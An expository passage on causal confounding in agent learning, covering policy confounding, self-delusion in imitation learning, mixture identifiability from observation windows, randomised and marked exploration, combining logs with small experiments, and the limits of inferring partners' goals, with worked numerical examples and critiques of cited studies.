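Suau and colleagues tested trained agents in a version of the maze with an icy patch that pushed them from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, often went to the wrong goal. PPO learns from *on-policy data*, meaning data gathered while the agent follows its current way of acting, so late in training the data came almost entirely from the two paths the agent usually took. DQN, which also learns from stored earlier experience, handled the ice well when it kept the last 100,000 steps, but got worse when it kept only 10,000.

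Replacing 20 per cent of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the problem in this maze. In another task, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door, random noise was not enough. All these experiments used small grid worlds. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies that found policy confounding in practice. It also examines whether agents could avoid it by learning an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

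An agent could form similar habits with partners. Suppose it always emails wary sellers and phones trusting ones. It may eventually rely on the channel alone to tell them apart, and then misjudge a wary seller who phones. More emails to wary sellers and calls to trusting ones would only strengthen the habit.

### Predicting well and adapting badly

*Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model of a partner can also fit the data better by ignoring a distinction that will matter later. In the paper's construction, a partner starts as type 0 and later switches to type 1. The agent earns 1 if its action matches the type and loses 1 otherwise. Only action 1 reveals anything about the type.

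Suppose one learner's model gives signal 0 a probability of 0.9 for both types. A second learner's model gives it 0.9 for type 0 and 0.1 for type 1, and that learner's belief in type 1 never falls below 5 per cent. Before the switch, every informative signal is 0. The first learner predicts each one with probability 0.9, and the second with at most 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the model that ignores type predicts better. After the switch, the second learner comes to favour type 1 after at most two informative signals, while the first learner's belief about the type never changes.

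Shukla and colleagues show that the mismatch remains even when both learners receive informative signals on exactly the same schedule before the switch. It therefore doesn't depend on learners with different models acting differently and so getting different amounts of information. The underlying problem is that a score based on past data doesn't reward a model for making distinctions that weren't needed to fit those data.

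Their own method, ESL, maintains a belief about each partner over a small set of shared behaviour patterns, and slowly adjusts the patterns as data arrive. They tested it on twelve games with three actions per player: four cooperative, four coordination and four adversarial. One learner faced three opponents whose behaviour switched every 200 rounds and occasionally in between. The main measure was regret after a switch, the payoff the learner missed by not responding optimally to the opponent's new behaviour, summed over encounters up to 100 rounds after each switch.

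ESL had the lowest average regret overall, 163, and the lowest in eight of the twelve games. Of the three other methods for tracking hidden behaviour, the one that explicitly allowed for switches predicted the opponents' actions best but had the highest regret, 208. Online EM, which also learns its behaviour patterns as it plays, did slightly better than ESL in a separate test with medium-sized changes in behaviour.

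The researchers also hid some of the opponents' actions at random:

| Share of actions the learner saw | ESL | Online EM | Fixed patterns | Fixed patterns, allowing for switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 163.0 | 187.1 | 203.6 | 207.8 |
| 80% | 167.7 | 189.1 | 202.8 | 212.8 |
| 60% | 173.1 | 192.2 | 203.2 | 221.9 |
| 40% | 182.4 | 196.2 | 205.3 | 236.1 |

ESL suffered more than Online EM when it saw fewer actions, and its lead fell from 24 points to 14. But the experiment hid actions at random, which only slows learning. A buyer that makes no high offers never sees responses to them, so the experiment does not test the problem in the offer example. The regret figures also depend heavily on how randomly the learner acts. When ESL more consistently chose the action it rated best, its regret fell from 158 to 81, although its predictions were the same.

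The paper's main theorem shows that, in the long run, the learned patterns approach a set of states in which the patterns, the beliefs and the data they generate are consistent with one another, though the patterns may keep moving within that set. A fixed point may resemble a self-confirming equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee one, and it does not show that the agent recovers the true types. It also requires adjustments that shrink over time and assumes that the effects of changing beliefs average out between updates, an assumption that Shukla and colleagues have not verified for the full system. The main experiments used constant adjustments and updated after every two observations, so the theorem does not cover them.

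### The price of trying something else

The buyer that assigns the eager type a probability of 0.3 expects to lose 4 − 3.72 = 0.28 by making one high offer. If the seller accepts, the probability rises to 0.44, which makes another high offer worthwhile. Suppose the buyer then keeps making high offers until the first refusal and returns to low ones after that. Its expected gain is 0.19 over the next two rounds, less than the 0.28 loss, but 0.41 over three. The first high offer is therefore worthwhile if at least three rounds remain after it.

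This is why Fudenberg and Levine expect patient players to correct more false beliefs than impatient ones, who may never experiment. Patient players have reason to learn how others respond to a single departure from normal play, but their false beliefs about what would happen after two or more departures can persist, because those situations rarely arise. A buyer might learn how the seller reacts to a high offer and still be wrong about how it would react to a low offer after several high ones.

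These learning models usually assume that players do not try to influence their opponents' future behaviour. That is reasonable for strangers who meet once, but a long-term partner may react to the test. Suppose that a seller who has once received a high offer accepts low ones with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4. Low offers then earn the buyer an average of only 3 a round, so it does at least as well with high offers whichever type of seller it faces. After the test it expects to earn 3.72 a round, compared with 4 before. Because the test lowers its expected earnings by 0.28 in every later round, testing is not worthwhile however patient the buyer is.

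The risk of losing a partner limits experimentation in a similar way. If the buyer knew the seller's type, it could earn an average of 0.3 × 5.4 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.42 a round. So even a perfect test of the seller's type would not be worthwhile if the probability of driving the seller away were above 1 − 4/4.42, or about 9.5 per cent. This assumes that the buyer has no other seller. A buyer with many sellers could test a few and use the results with the rest, but it must count the sellers who leave to avoid selection bias.

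## When a longer observation window helps

A learner can collect more data by watching more partners or by watching each partner for longer. An *observation window* is the run of consecutive observations of one partner that the learner can use together. The learner can draw conclusions from a few hundred three-round windows that it cannot draw from a million single rounds.

### More partners, or more rounds with each

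Suppose each partner cooperates at a fixed rate of its own, independently from round to round. The table compares three possible populations of partners.

| Population | Cooperates in one round | In both of two rounds | In all of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cooperate at rate 0.9, half at 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.378 |
| 80% cooperate at rate 0.75, 20% never | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.3375 |
| All cooperate at rate 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.216 |

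Each entry is an average over partners. In the first population, for example, the chance that a partner cooperates in both of two rounds is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.45.

A learner that meets every partner once sees 60 per cent cooperation in all three populations, however many partners it meets. Watching each partner twice rules out the third population but cannot separate the first two, because each two-round pattern is as common in one as in the other. Watching each partner for three rounds separates them. The gap between 0.378 and 0.3375 is about two standard errors once the learner has seen about 570 partners.

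The difference affects how the learner should treat a partner who has refused twice. That partner will cooperate next time with probability 0.31 in the first population and 0.15 in the second.

If the learner assumes that there are two types, it can calculate their rates from the three-round data. Let s be the sum of the two rates and q their product. Each rate p then satisfies p² = sp − q. Averaging this equation over partners, first as it stands and then after multiplying it by p, gives

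0.45 = 0.6s − q

0.378 = 0.45s − 0.6q.

The solution is s = 1.2 and q = 0.27, so the rates are 0.9 and 0.3. Since the overall rate is 0.6, half the partners must be of each type.

### How long the window has to be

With two types, there are three unknowns: two rates and the share of one type. Windows of three rounds supply three numbers, which is just enough. With m types, there are m rates and m − 1 free shares, or 2m − 1 unknowns.

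Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved that this count holds for observations of any kind, not only yes-or-no actions. Windows of 2m − 1 observations identify any mixture of m types among all mixtures of at most m types. For every m, windows of 2m − 2 observations fail to identify some mixture. The first two populations in the table are an example with m = 2.

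The theorem assumes that the observations in a window are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A partner that tires, learns or retaliates violates this assumption. The learner must also know which observations came from the same partner. If a log omits partners' identities, all its windows have length one, even if it contains thousands of rounds with each partner.

The limit on the number of types matters too. Suppose 28.125 per cent of partners cooperate at rate 0.2, another 28.125 per cent always cooperate, and the rest cooperate at rate 0.6. This population matches the first one in the table exactly in windows of up to three rounds. Windows of four rounds distinguish them, because the probability of cooperation in all four is 0.338 in this population and 0.332 in the first. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher,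 2022) cites a 2019 result that 2m observations are always enough to rule out rival mixtures with any number of types.

Richer observations can shorten the window. If the types' distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, three observations identify the mixture and four rule out rivals of any size, however many types there are. Yes-or-no actions allow at most two linearly independent distributions. For cases in between, Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher show that if every set of k types is linearly independent, n observations identify the mixture when

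2m − 1 ≤ (k − 1)n.

With ten types and yes-or-no actions, k is 2 and the learner needs 19 observations per partner. If the partner has seven possible responses, k will usually be 7, and four observations are enough. So it can help to record what a partner offered instead of only whether it agreed.

These results concern what a learner can infer about the population from unlimited windows. Once it knows the types, it may need only a short window to classify a new partner. In the first population, each cooperation triples the odds that the partner is the more cooperative type, and each refusal divides them by seven. If the partner is that type, the learner reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about four rounds on average.

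### Comparing each partner with itself

In the running example, whether the partner had time to spare changed from round to round. Now suppose that half the partners always have time and the other half never do. The logged agent still helps partners with time in 80 per cent of rounds and the others in 20 per cent. With one round per partner, the log looks exactly as before and still gives an effect of +0.20.

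If the log contains two rounds per partner, 32 per cent of the windows include one round with help and one without. In these windows, the learner can subtract the partner's response without help from its response with help. The difference averages −0.10, whether or not the partner has time. Whether a partner has time stays the same across both rounds, so its effect cancels and the learner gets the right answer without knowing who has time. With about 460 partners watched for two rounds each, the estimate is typically two standard errors from zero.

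Economists call this a fixed-effects comparison. It works for any number of partner types, even if every partner is different. But it uses only partners who received both actions, which is 67 per cent of them after five rounds and 89 per cent after ten. If help affected partners differently, the result might not apply to those who were always or never helped.

The comparison also assumes that past outcomes do not drive later help. Suppose that help has no effect and every partner reciprocates half the time. The logged agent tosses a coin to decide whether to help in the first round, and helps in the second only if the partner reciprocated in the first. Two kinds of window then contain both actions:

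- The agent helped, the partner did not reciprocate, and the agent withheld help. The response to help was 0, and the response without help averages 0.5.
- The agent did not help, the partner reciprocated, and the agent then helped. The response without help was 1, and the response to help averages 0.5.

Both give a difference of −0.50, although the true effect is zero. Adding partners makes this wrong estimate more precise. Adding rounds per partner shrinks the error, because each partner's rates with and without help both converge to 0.5. The method also works only if the effect of help ends with the round, since a partner who is still grateful would behave differently in the next one.

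None of this works if the partner's spare time is redrawn every round. Comparing a partner with itself then gives the same +0.20 as the whole log, even over a thousand rounds.

### Lasting and momentary confounders in longer tasks

The same distinction matters when actions change the situation for later ones. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) study how to estimate the value of a new policy from records of an old one that may have used hidden information. In their setting, the hidden information affects the next state, while the reward depends only on the recorded state and action and is at most 1 per step. They contrast an accident during a patient's treatment, which is a new event, with an unrecorded genetic condition, which lasts throughout.

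When the hidden factor is redrawn at every step, two environments with two logging policies can generate identical data even though the new policy's value differs between the environments by 2εH, where H is the number of steps and ε measures the strength of the confounding. With ten steps and ε = 0.49, the difference is 9.8 out of a maximum of 10. Limiting how strongly the logging policy could respond to the hidden factor narrows this gap but does not close it, and the gap grows with the length of the task.

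When the factor stays fixed for a whole record, Kausik and colleagues can recover the correct value. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort the records into groups according to how the environment responded.
2. Estimate the new policy's value separately in each group.
3. Average the results, weighting each group by its share of the records.

In the lasting version of the running example, this would separate partners who have time from those who don't. Averaging over the two groups would then give the correct rates of 0.45 with help and 0.55 without it.

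The guarantee requires a known number of groups and rules of behaviour that don't change within a record. Any two groups must respond measurably differently in some situation that both often reach, and the old policy must have covered the situations and actions that the new one will use. Each record must also be long compared with the time the process takes to settle into its long-run pattern. Kausik and colleagues prove that this minimum length is unavoidable, so more short records cannot make up for it. The length their method needs also increases slowly with the number of records, because it must put every record in the right group.

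One experiment tested the method on simulated sepsis patients whose diabetes status was hidden. Blood glucose was also hidden while the patients were sorted, because it would have revealed who had diabetes. With 60-step records, the method did much better than versions that ignored the confounder, and the result depended heavily on how well the patients were sorted.

A persistent hidden factor can also cause errors when the method does not treat the window as a whole. Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard technique, works backwards from the end of the task and predicts future reward from the current recorded state alone. Kausik and colleagues give an example with a persistent hidden factor in which the true value grows in proportion to H, but the estimate grows only with the logarithm of H. This gap remains with unlimited data, even though the old policy ignored the hidden factor.

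### Learning to imitate an expert who knows more

An agent that imitates an expert can use the same idea to avoid self-delusion. If the hidden fact stays the same throughout a demonstration, the imitator can try to infer it from how the environment responds, without treating its own actions as evidence. *Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three settings by the data this inference requires.

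| Data available | When it is enough |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | Each demonstration covers every action in every situation again and again |
| Demonstrations and the agent's own exploration | The exploration has that coverage, and the environment's responses in the demonstrations reveal the hidden fact |
| Demonstrations and answers from the expert during training | Neither of the other conditions holds, for instance because the expert visits only situations in which the hidden fact makes no difference to the response |

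In the first setting, the imitator can work out from a single long demonstration how the environment responds and how the expert behaves for one value of the hidden fact, although the proof strictly requires infinitely long demonstrations. In the second setting, the agent explores without knowing the hidden fact, so its actions carry no extra information about it. The agent learns to identify the fact from the environment's responses, does the same for the demonstrations, and then learns what the expert does for each value of the fact.

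Vuorio and colleagues tested a method for the second setting on the five-armed gambling machine described earlier, with 100 pulls per game. It closely matched the ideal policy that treats its own pulls as interventions. They then tried three simulated control tasks. In one, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. Even with unlimited expert data, an ordinary imitator with a memory performed much worse than one trained with access to the hidden facts. Their method matched DAgger, which can query the expert throughout training, in two tasks and came close in the third.

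*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) examined whether an ordinary imitator would eventually match the expert if given a long enough history. In its version of the gambling machine, each pull gives a noisy signal of whether the arm was the right one. At some noise levels the imitator matched the expert after 2,000 pulls, but at others it repeated its first, random choice for ever and was right in only one game in five. A small change in the noise could switch it from one outcome to the other.

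Such a sharp boundary arises because each pull of a wrong arm has two opposing effects on the imitator's confidence in that arm, and more pulls only reinforce the larger effect. Suppose the expert chooses the right arm 90 per cent of the time and each of the other four 2.5 per cent. An imitator that counts its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds of that arm, relative to any other, by 0.9/0.025 = 36. If the arm is wrong and the signal is 95 per cent accurate, the signal typically divides those odds by about 14 per pull. This is less than 36, so the imitator becomes more confident in the wrong arm the longer it plays. If the signal is 98 per cent accurate, the typical factor is about 42, and the imitator moves on to another arm.

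Imitators that correctly treated their pulls as their own matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. Swamy and colleagues prove that an imitator trained on its own interactions will match the expert if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the imitator can recover from early mistakes. In several continuous control tasks, imitators trained only on recordings did worse with access to history than without it.

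### Inferring the partner from history

An agent that gathers its own data avoids most of these difficulties and can concentrate on working out what situation it is in. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which a hidden yes-or-no variable stays fixed for a game and determines the best way to play. In two of them, the agent chooses between arms for 12 steps, and the hint it receives at each step is wrong 35 or 45 per cent of the time. In another, it plays blackjack with a deck that has too many low or too many high cards. In the last, it crosses a grid on which the variable decides which path is safe. The experiments compared a standard agent with one that was told the variable and one that inferred it from the game so far.

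| Task | Standard agent | Told the hidden variable | Infers it from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints wrong 35% of the time | 86.7% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Hints wrong 45% of the time | 60.1% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Grid crossing | 73.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Blackjack with a biased deck | 78.3% | 98.7% | 99.2% |

The figures are success rates. History evidently helped a great deal, but inferring the variable can't be better than knowing it, so the small advantages in the last column probably reflect differences in training. The hints alone can't explain the reported 100 per cent accuracy in identifying the variable, because a majority vote over 12 hints would be right about 85 per cent of the time at the lower noise level and 63 per cent at the higher one. The history also included the agent's rewards, which presumably supplied the rest of the information. Although da Costa Cunha and colleagues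 call these tasks confounded, the hidden variable influenced the agent's choices only through what the agent had seen. The experiments therefore show that a longer window helps to infer a lasting fact, but they do not test whether it removes confounding from someone else's records.

Inferring a partner's type is harder when the agent cannot see what the partner does. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) trains a network to reconstruct partners' observations and actions from the agent's own history. The agent needs access to its partners' information only during training. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. Its agent sees only a five-by-five area around itself. From labelled records of its earlier games, it learns to recognise which of several known teams it has joined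 and what task the team is doing, and it gives more weight to the policy that suits the most likely team and task.

Two versions of the agent played foraging and hunting games on grids with up to 970,200 states. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and an original member of the team scores 1, one version scored at least 0.90 in 10 of 12 comparisons and the other in 11. Slow agents can still score well on this scale because random players are much slower. In the larger hunting game, one version took 79 steps on average without knowing the task, compared with 18 for a similar agent that knew it and 12 for an original teammate. It still scored 0.85 because a random player took 458.

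The agent had used a different policy with each team in the training records, so its own actions were evidence of which team it was with, which could have led to self-delusion. It still identified every team and task correctly by the end, so the observations seem to have outweighed any such evidence from its actions. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test it with unfamiliar teams.

In Weis and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the agent is not told who its partner is. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent trained only against such strategies learned to recognise them during a game and shift to the best response within the 100 rounds.

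Partners learn to exploit this adaptation. When Weis and colleagues froze the agent and trained a second one against it, the second agent got the first to cooperate on unequal terms and took the larger share of the reward. A longer history thus gives a partner more opportunity to influence the agent's conclusions.

### When more history makes things worse

An imitator can also perform worse because it receives more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to drive from video of a human driver. If the video includes the dashboard, the car can see a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. When it later drives by itself, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off and only braking would switch it on.

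"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested the effect of adding the previous action to an imitator's input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In each task, the imitators with and without the previous action had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations. Those without it approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level or never reached it. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored fewer points.

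They also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators to drive in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's recent positions.

| Input | Prediction error on expert data (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Adding history improved the model's predictions but roughly doubled the number of collisions. Anyone choosing between the two models by their error on held-out recordings would have chosen the one that drove worse.

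An imitator may merely repeat its last action for either of two reasons, which call for different remedies. If the recordings show everything the expert acted on, and the previous action is only an easier clue, then enough data and a flexible enough model can in principle solve the problem, as Swamy and colleagues note. If the expert acted on something hidden, more recordings do not help, as with self-delusion. In the lasting version of the running example, the logged agent repeats its previous action 68 per cent of the time because it knows which partners have time. An imitator that learns this pattern will repeat its own first, uninformed choice just as often.

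De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs. Finding the right subset requires information beyond the original recordings, which they get by trying out the resulting policies or by asking the expert about situations in which the policies disagree.

Partners that change within the window cause a different problem. Suppose a partner's spare time has a 10 per cent chance of being redrawn between one round and the next. Comparing adjacent rounds with and without help then gives an effect of about −0.06 instead of −0.10. If the chance is 24 per cent, the effect seems to vanish, and above that it appears positive. Longer windows make the error larger. Even at 10 per cent, the estimate from a partner's whole history approaches +0.20 as the history grows, because the early and late rounds have less and less in common. The learner does better to compare only rounds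 that are close together, though it then has fewer comparisons to average. The same difficulty arises with partners that are also learning, because their earlier responses may come from a strategy they have abandoned.

Finally, a longer history contains more variables to adjust for, and adjusting for some of them creates bias where there was none. Suppose help has no effect on reciprocation. The logged agent helps with probability 0.8 when it has plenty of resources and 0.2 when it does not. Generous partners reciprocate with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. Half the agents have plenty of resources, half the partners are generous, and an agent's resources are unrelated to its partner's generosity. Partners then reciprocate half the time whether or not the agent helps, so comparing the two cases without adjustment correctly shows no effect.

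Suppose the learner also has a record of whether an earlier joint project succeeded. The project succeeded if the agent had plenty of resources, the partner was generous, or both, so success is a collider. When a project succeeded but the agent did not help afterwards, the agent probably lacked resources, so the partner was probably generous. Among pairs with a successful project, partners reciprocate 53 per cent of the time after help and 70 per cent without it. A learner that adjusts for the earlier success will wrongly conclude that help makes partners less likely to reciprocate. It could avoid the mistake by ignoring the project, or by watching each partner for long enough to measure its generosity directly.

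## What experiments add: randomised actions and varied settings

A learner that can act has a simpler remedy for confounding than any correction to the log, which is to randomise its actions. In the running example, it can toss a coin in each round and help if the coin lands heads. The coin is independent of the partner's spare time, so on average half the partners who receive help have spare time, as do half of those who receive none. The toss is therefore an intervention that removes the arrow from U to A. This cuts the path through U, so P(y | a) equals P(y | do(a)).

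The learner doesn't have to record U or even suspect that it exists, because the coin is unrelated to every possible confounder. In a short experiment, partners who have time may still happen to turn up more often after heads. This imbalance is part of the variance, so it shrinks with more rounds.

Suppose the learner helps in a randomly chosen half of n rounds. With reciprocation rates of 0.45 and 0.55, the estimated effect has a variance of 0.99/n, by the same calculation as for the log. Because randomising removes the bias, this variance is also the expected squared error. It falls below 0.09, the squared error of an infinitely long log, once n reaches 12.

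With only twelve rounds, the estimate has the right sign 53 per cent of the time and the wrong sign 26 per cent, and is exactly zero otherwise. It is more reliable than the log only because the log is so misleading. With about 400 rounds, the standard error is 0.05 and the estimate has the right sign about 98 per cent of the time.

### Marked and unmarked randomness

Agents often act at random only some of the time. Suppose the logged agent decides whether to help by tossing a coin in a share s of its rounds and otherwise helps as before. If the log doesn't mark the coin-toss rounds, the learner has to pool all rounds. The difference in the share of partners with time between rounds with and without help then falls from 0.6 to 0.6(1 − s), and the confounding bias is 0.30(1 − s). If the log does mark the coin-toss rounds, the learner can avoid the bias by using only those.

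| Share of random rounds | Pooled estimate, rounds unmarked | Standard error from the marked rounds in a log of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.185 | 0.044 |
| 20% | +0.14 | 0.022 |
| 50% | +0.05 | 0.014 |
| 80% | −0.04 | 0.011 |

When the data don't mark which actions were randomised, the pooled estimate has the wrong sign until two thirds of the actions are random. Randomising 5 per cent of the actions is enough to show that helping does harm if the random ones are marked.

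The mark has to cover every round in which the coin set the agent's action, including those in which the agent would have done the same anyway. Rounds in which the coin changed the action are badly confounded on their own. In these rounds, the partner probably had no time if the coin imposed help that the agent would have refused, and probably had time if the coin withheld help that the agent would have given. Reciprocation in these rounds is 30 per cent after help and 70 per cent without, an apparent effect of −0.40.

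Unmarked randomness is of some use if the learner has both s and a long log from before the coin tosses began. With s = 0.2, reciprocated help occurs in 28.5 per cent of rounds. The agent's old habits account for 0.8 × 30 = 24 points of that. The other 4.5 points come from the 10 per cent of rounds in which the coin chose help, which gives the correct rate of 4.5 / 10 = 0.45. But to reach the same precision as the marked version, this subtraction needs at least five times as many rounds, and it fails if the agent's habits have changed since the earlier log.

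### What randomness does for world models

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* tests partial randomisation on a larger scale. A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and the agents' actions. The study trained such models on recordings of expert teams whose actions it had partly randomised, each agent independently of the others:

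P(action | state) = (1 − σ) × expert's probability + σ × random probability.

Here σ is the share called s above. This is a *soft intervention*, which changes the probabilities of actions without fixing the action. The study used three coordination tasks. In Two-Door, agents must open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, they must reach their goals without colliding. In Giveway, two agents meet in a narrow corridor with one recess where they can pass.

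The models then had to predict what would happen when the agents behaved adversarially, which the experts never did. In Navigation and Giveway, the prediction error fell by one to two orders of magnitude as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.99. Two-Door showed no such trend with the standard dataset, according to the appendix, although the main text reports a steady fall in all three tasks. The trend appeared in Two-Door only with about 24 times as much data, and the error then fell by about one order of magnitude.

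Some of the models also received a causal graph, estimated from the same recordings, of which variables affect which. Across 1,240 trained models, more accurate graphs went with better predictions when similar models in the same task were compared, with a correlation of 0.59 between graph error and prediction error. But the correlation was 0.69 for models that never received a graph. Randomness improved both the graphs and the predictions, so it confounded the study's own results. With σ held fixed, the correlation was −0.01. The graph did help in some cases, mainly when a model saw only part of the state and had to predict movement in a stretched version of the Two-Door room, where its error was about half that of a model without a graph.

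So randomness produced most of the gain. The study's explanation is that randomness breaks the confounding caused by the agents' hidden intentions, but its equations give a reason to doubt this. In them, the next state depends on the current state, the joint action and physical noise, and intent affects only the actions. In the running example's terms, there is an arrow from U to A but none from U to Y. If a model is given the full state and everyone's actions, there is therefore no confounding to remove, and it would learn the right physics from recordings of experts if they contained every action in every state.

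Recordings of expert play can lack overlap, as the data did for the buyer who made only low offers. The study shows how severe this can be in noughts and crosses. Two experts who never deviate play the same game every time, so their recordings contain at most 10 of the 5,478 reachable boards, however many games they play. With wholly random play, about 3,000 games cover 90 per cent of the boards. The study's theoretical bound on prediction error also depends on how often each action occurs in each state, and has no term for confounding.

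One dataset in the study was meant to separate the two explanations. It had the same boards as the randomised games but replaced every move with the expert's, and models trained on it did worse in every comparison. Because this dataset leaves out the unusual moves, the result shows that a model has to see different actions on the same board, but not that hidden intent had biased anything. A sharper test would match the number of examples of each board and move, and vary only whether the move was chosen at random or by an expert with a hidden aim. When the model sees everything relevant, the study's equations predict no difference between the two.

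Very high randomness sometimes made predictions worse. In Giveway, models trained at σ = 0.99 predicted near-expert play much worse than those trained at 0.25 to 0.5, because agents that move almost at random rarely reach the situations in which they have to coordinate. This also suggests that coverage matters, since more randomness should not have hurt if its only effect were to remove confounding.

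Confounding could still have affected the models that saw only part of the state, since an expert may have reacted to something hidden that also affected what happened next. It would also affect a learner that records its own side's actions but not its partner's, because a shared plan influences both. In those cases the random actions were unmarked and pooled with the rest, so some bias would remain. The study acknowledges that partial randomisation does not fully block the confounding path.

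### Correcting a large log with a small experiment

A learner may have a million logged rounds and a few hundred randomised ones. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, show how to use both when the effect varies with recorded characteristics x, such as the kind of task. Write τ(x) for the true effect and ω(x) for the difference between the two outcome rates in the log. Their method has three steps:

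1. Estimate ω(x) from the log with any flexible method, and call the result ω̂(x).
2. For each round of the experiment, compute qY, where Y is the outcome. If the experiment helps with probability e, q is 1/e after help and −1/(1 − e) without it. On average, qY equals τ(x).
3. Find the θ that makes the sum of (qY − ω̂(x) − θ·x)² over the experiment as small as possible. The corrected effect is ω̂(x) + θ·x.

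When a fair coin decides whether the agent helps, a reciprocated round counts as 2 after help and −2 without it, and every other round counts as 0. In the running example the average is 0.5 × 0.45 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.55 × 2 = −0.10, which is the correct value.

The running example has no x, so the correction is a single number, the experiment's average minus the log's +0.20. Adding that number to +0.20 gives the experiment's average, so the log contributes nothing to the result.

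The log starts to contribute when the effect is complicated and the bias is simple. Suppose there are 50 kinds of task, and the effect of help varies between them without any pattern, but the log overstates that effect by 0.30 in every task. An experiment of 400 rounds has only eight rounds per task, so the standard error of each task's effect is about 0.35. But all 400 rounds can be used together to estimate the shared bias, with a standard error of about 0.07, and the log gives the differences between tasks almost exactly.

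The method therefore assumes that the bias follows a simple known form, here a linear function of x. This assumption is weaker than assuming no hidden confounding, which would mean a bias of zero everywhere. It also lets the learner extend the line to correct the log for kinds of partner that were not in the experiment. However, the experiment provides no way to check the line for those partners, and the correction will be wrong if the logged agent acted for different hidden reasons with them.

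Kallus and colleagues tried the method on data from a Tennessee experiment that had randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. Their experimental data were a small random sample of rural and inner-city pupils. To make a confounded log, they took other pupils from all areas and deleted the higher-scoring half of those in small classes, which made small classes look worse than they were. The combined method predicted the effects in the held-out data more accurately than methods that used either dataset alone. The deletion was much the same for every kind of pupil, which probably suited a linear correction, and confounding in real logs may be less regular.

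Later methods change what the two datasets must have in common. *Combining Observational and Randomized Data for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2022) relies on structure that the datasets share, while *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) uses only the outcomes from small experiments of 50 to 128 people. In reinforcement learning, Gasse and colleagues fit one model with a hidden variable to both recorded demonstrations and the agent's own interactions, using a label to distinguish the two. The label serves the same purpose as the marks on the coin tosses. They tested the approach only on toy problems.

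### Inferring a partner's goals

An experiment with help measures how partners respond to help under the experiment's conditions. Knowing a partner's goals may help a learner predict what the partner will do under other conditions. Identifying those goals is a further problem, because behaviour depends on both what the partner wants and how it chooses.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given a suitable assumption about how the agent chooses. Three simple explanations always fit: the partner wants exactly what it does and chooses well, it wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option, or it wants nothing and acts from habit. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these three are about as simple as the behaviour itself, while a realistic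 account of a person's goals and biases is more complicated.

Watching the partner in more settings doesn't settle this by itself. It becomes useful once the learner assumes something about how the partner chooses, as a small example shows. A colleague decides each round whether to help. Helping costs the colleague c. It also puts the colleague in good standing for the next round, which is worth g, while refusing leads to poor standing. The colleague counts the next round at 0.9 of the current one and usually, though not always, picks the better option, so that

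log-odds of helping = −c + 0.9g.

The colleague helps 69 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. The colleague may find helping a chore (c = 1) but value good standing (g = 2), or may enjoy helping (c = −0.8) and not care about standing (g = 0). Both explanations would fit a million more rounds equally well.

If the colleague moves to a setting where nobody finds out who helped, helping no longer affects standing and the log-odds become −c. A colleague who cares about standing now helps 27 per cent of the time, while one who enjoys helping still does so 69 per cent of the time. A few dozen rounds would usually be enough to tell them apart.

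Even this test cannot distinguish the first colleague from a perverse one that enjoys helping (c = −1), dislikes good standing (g = −2) and favours the worse option as strongly as the others favour the better one. The two behave identically in both settings and would do so in any other, so only an assumption about how people choose can rule out the perverse colleague.

Rolland, Viano et al. (2022) give the general condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that each expert chooses as the first two colleagues do, favouring better options to a known degree, and that the learner knows how actions lead from state to state. Even then, for one expert in one setting, the learner can assign any long-run values to the S states and find rewards that produce the same behaviour, so S numbers remain undetermined.

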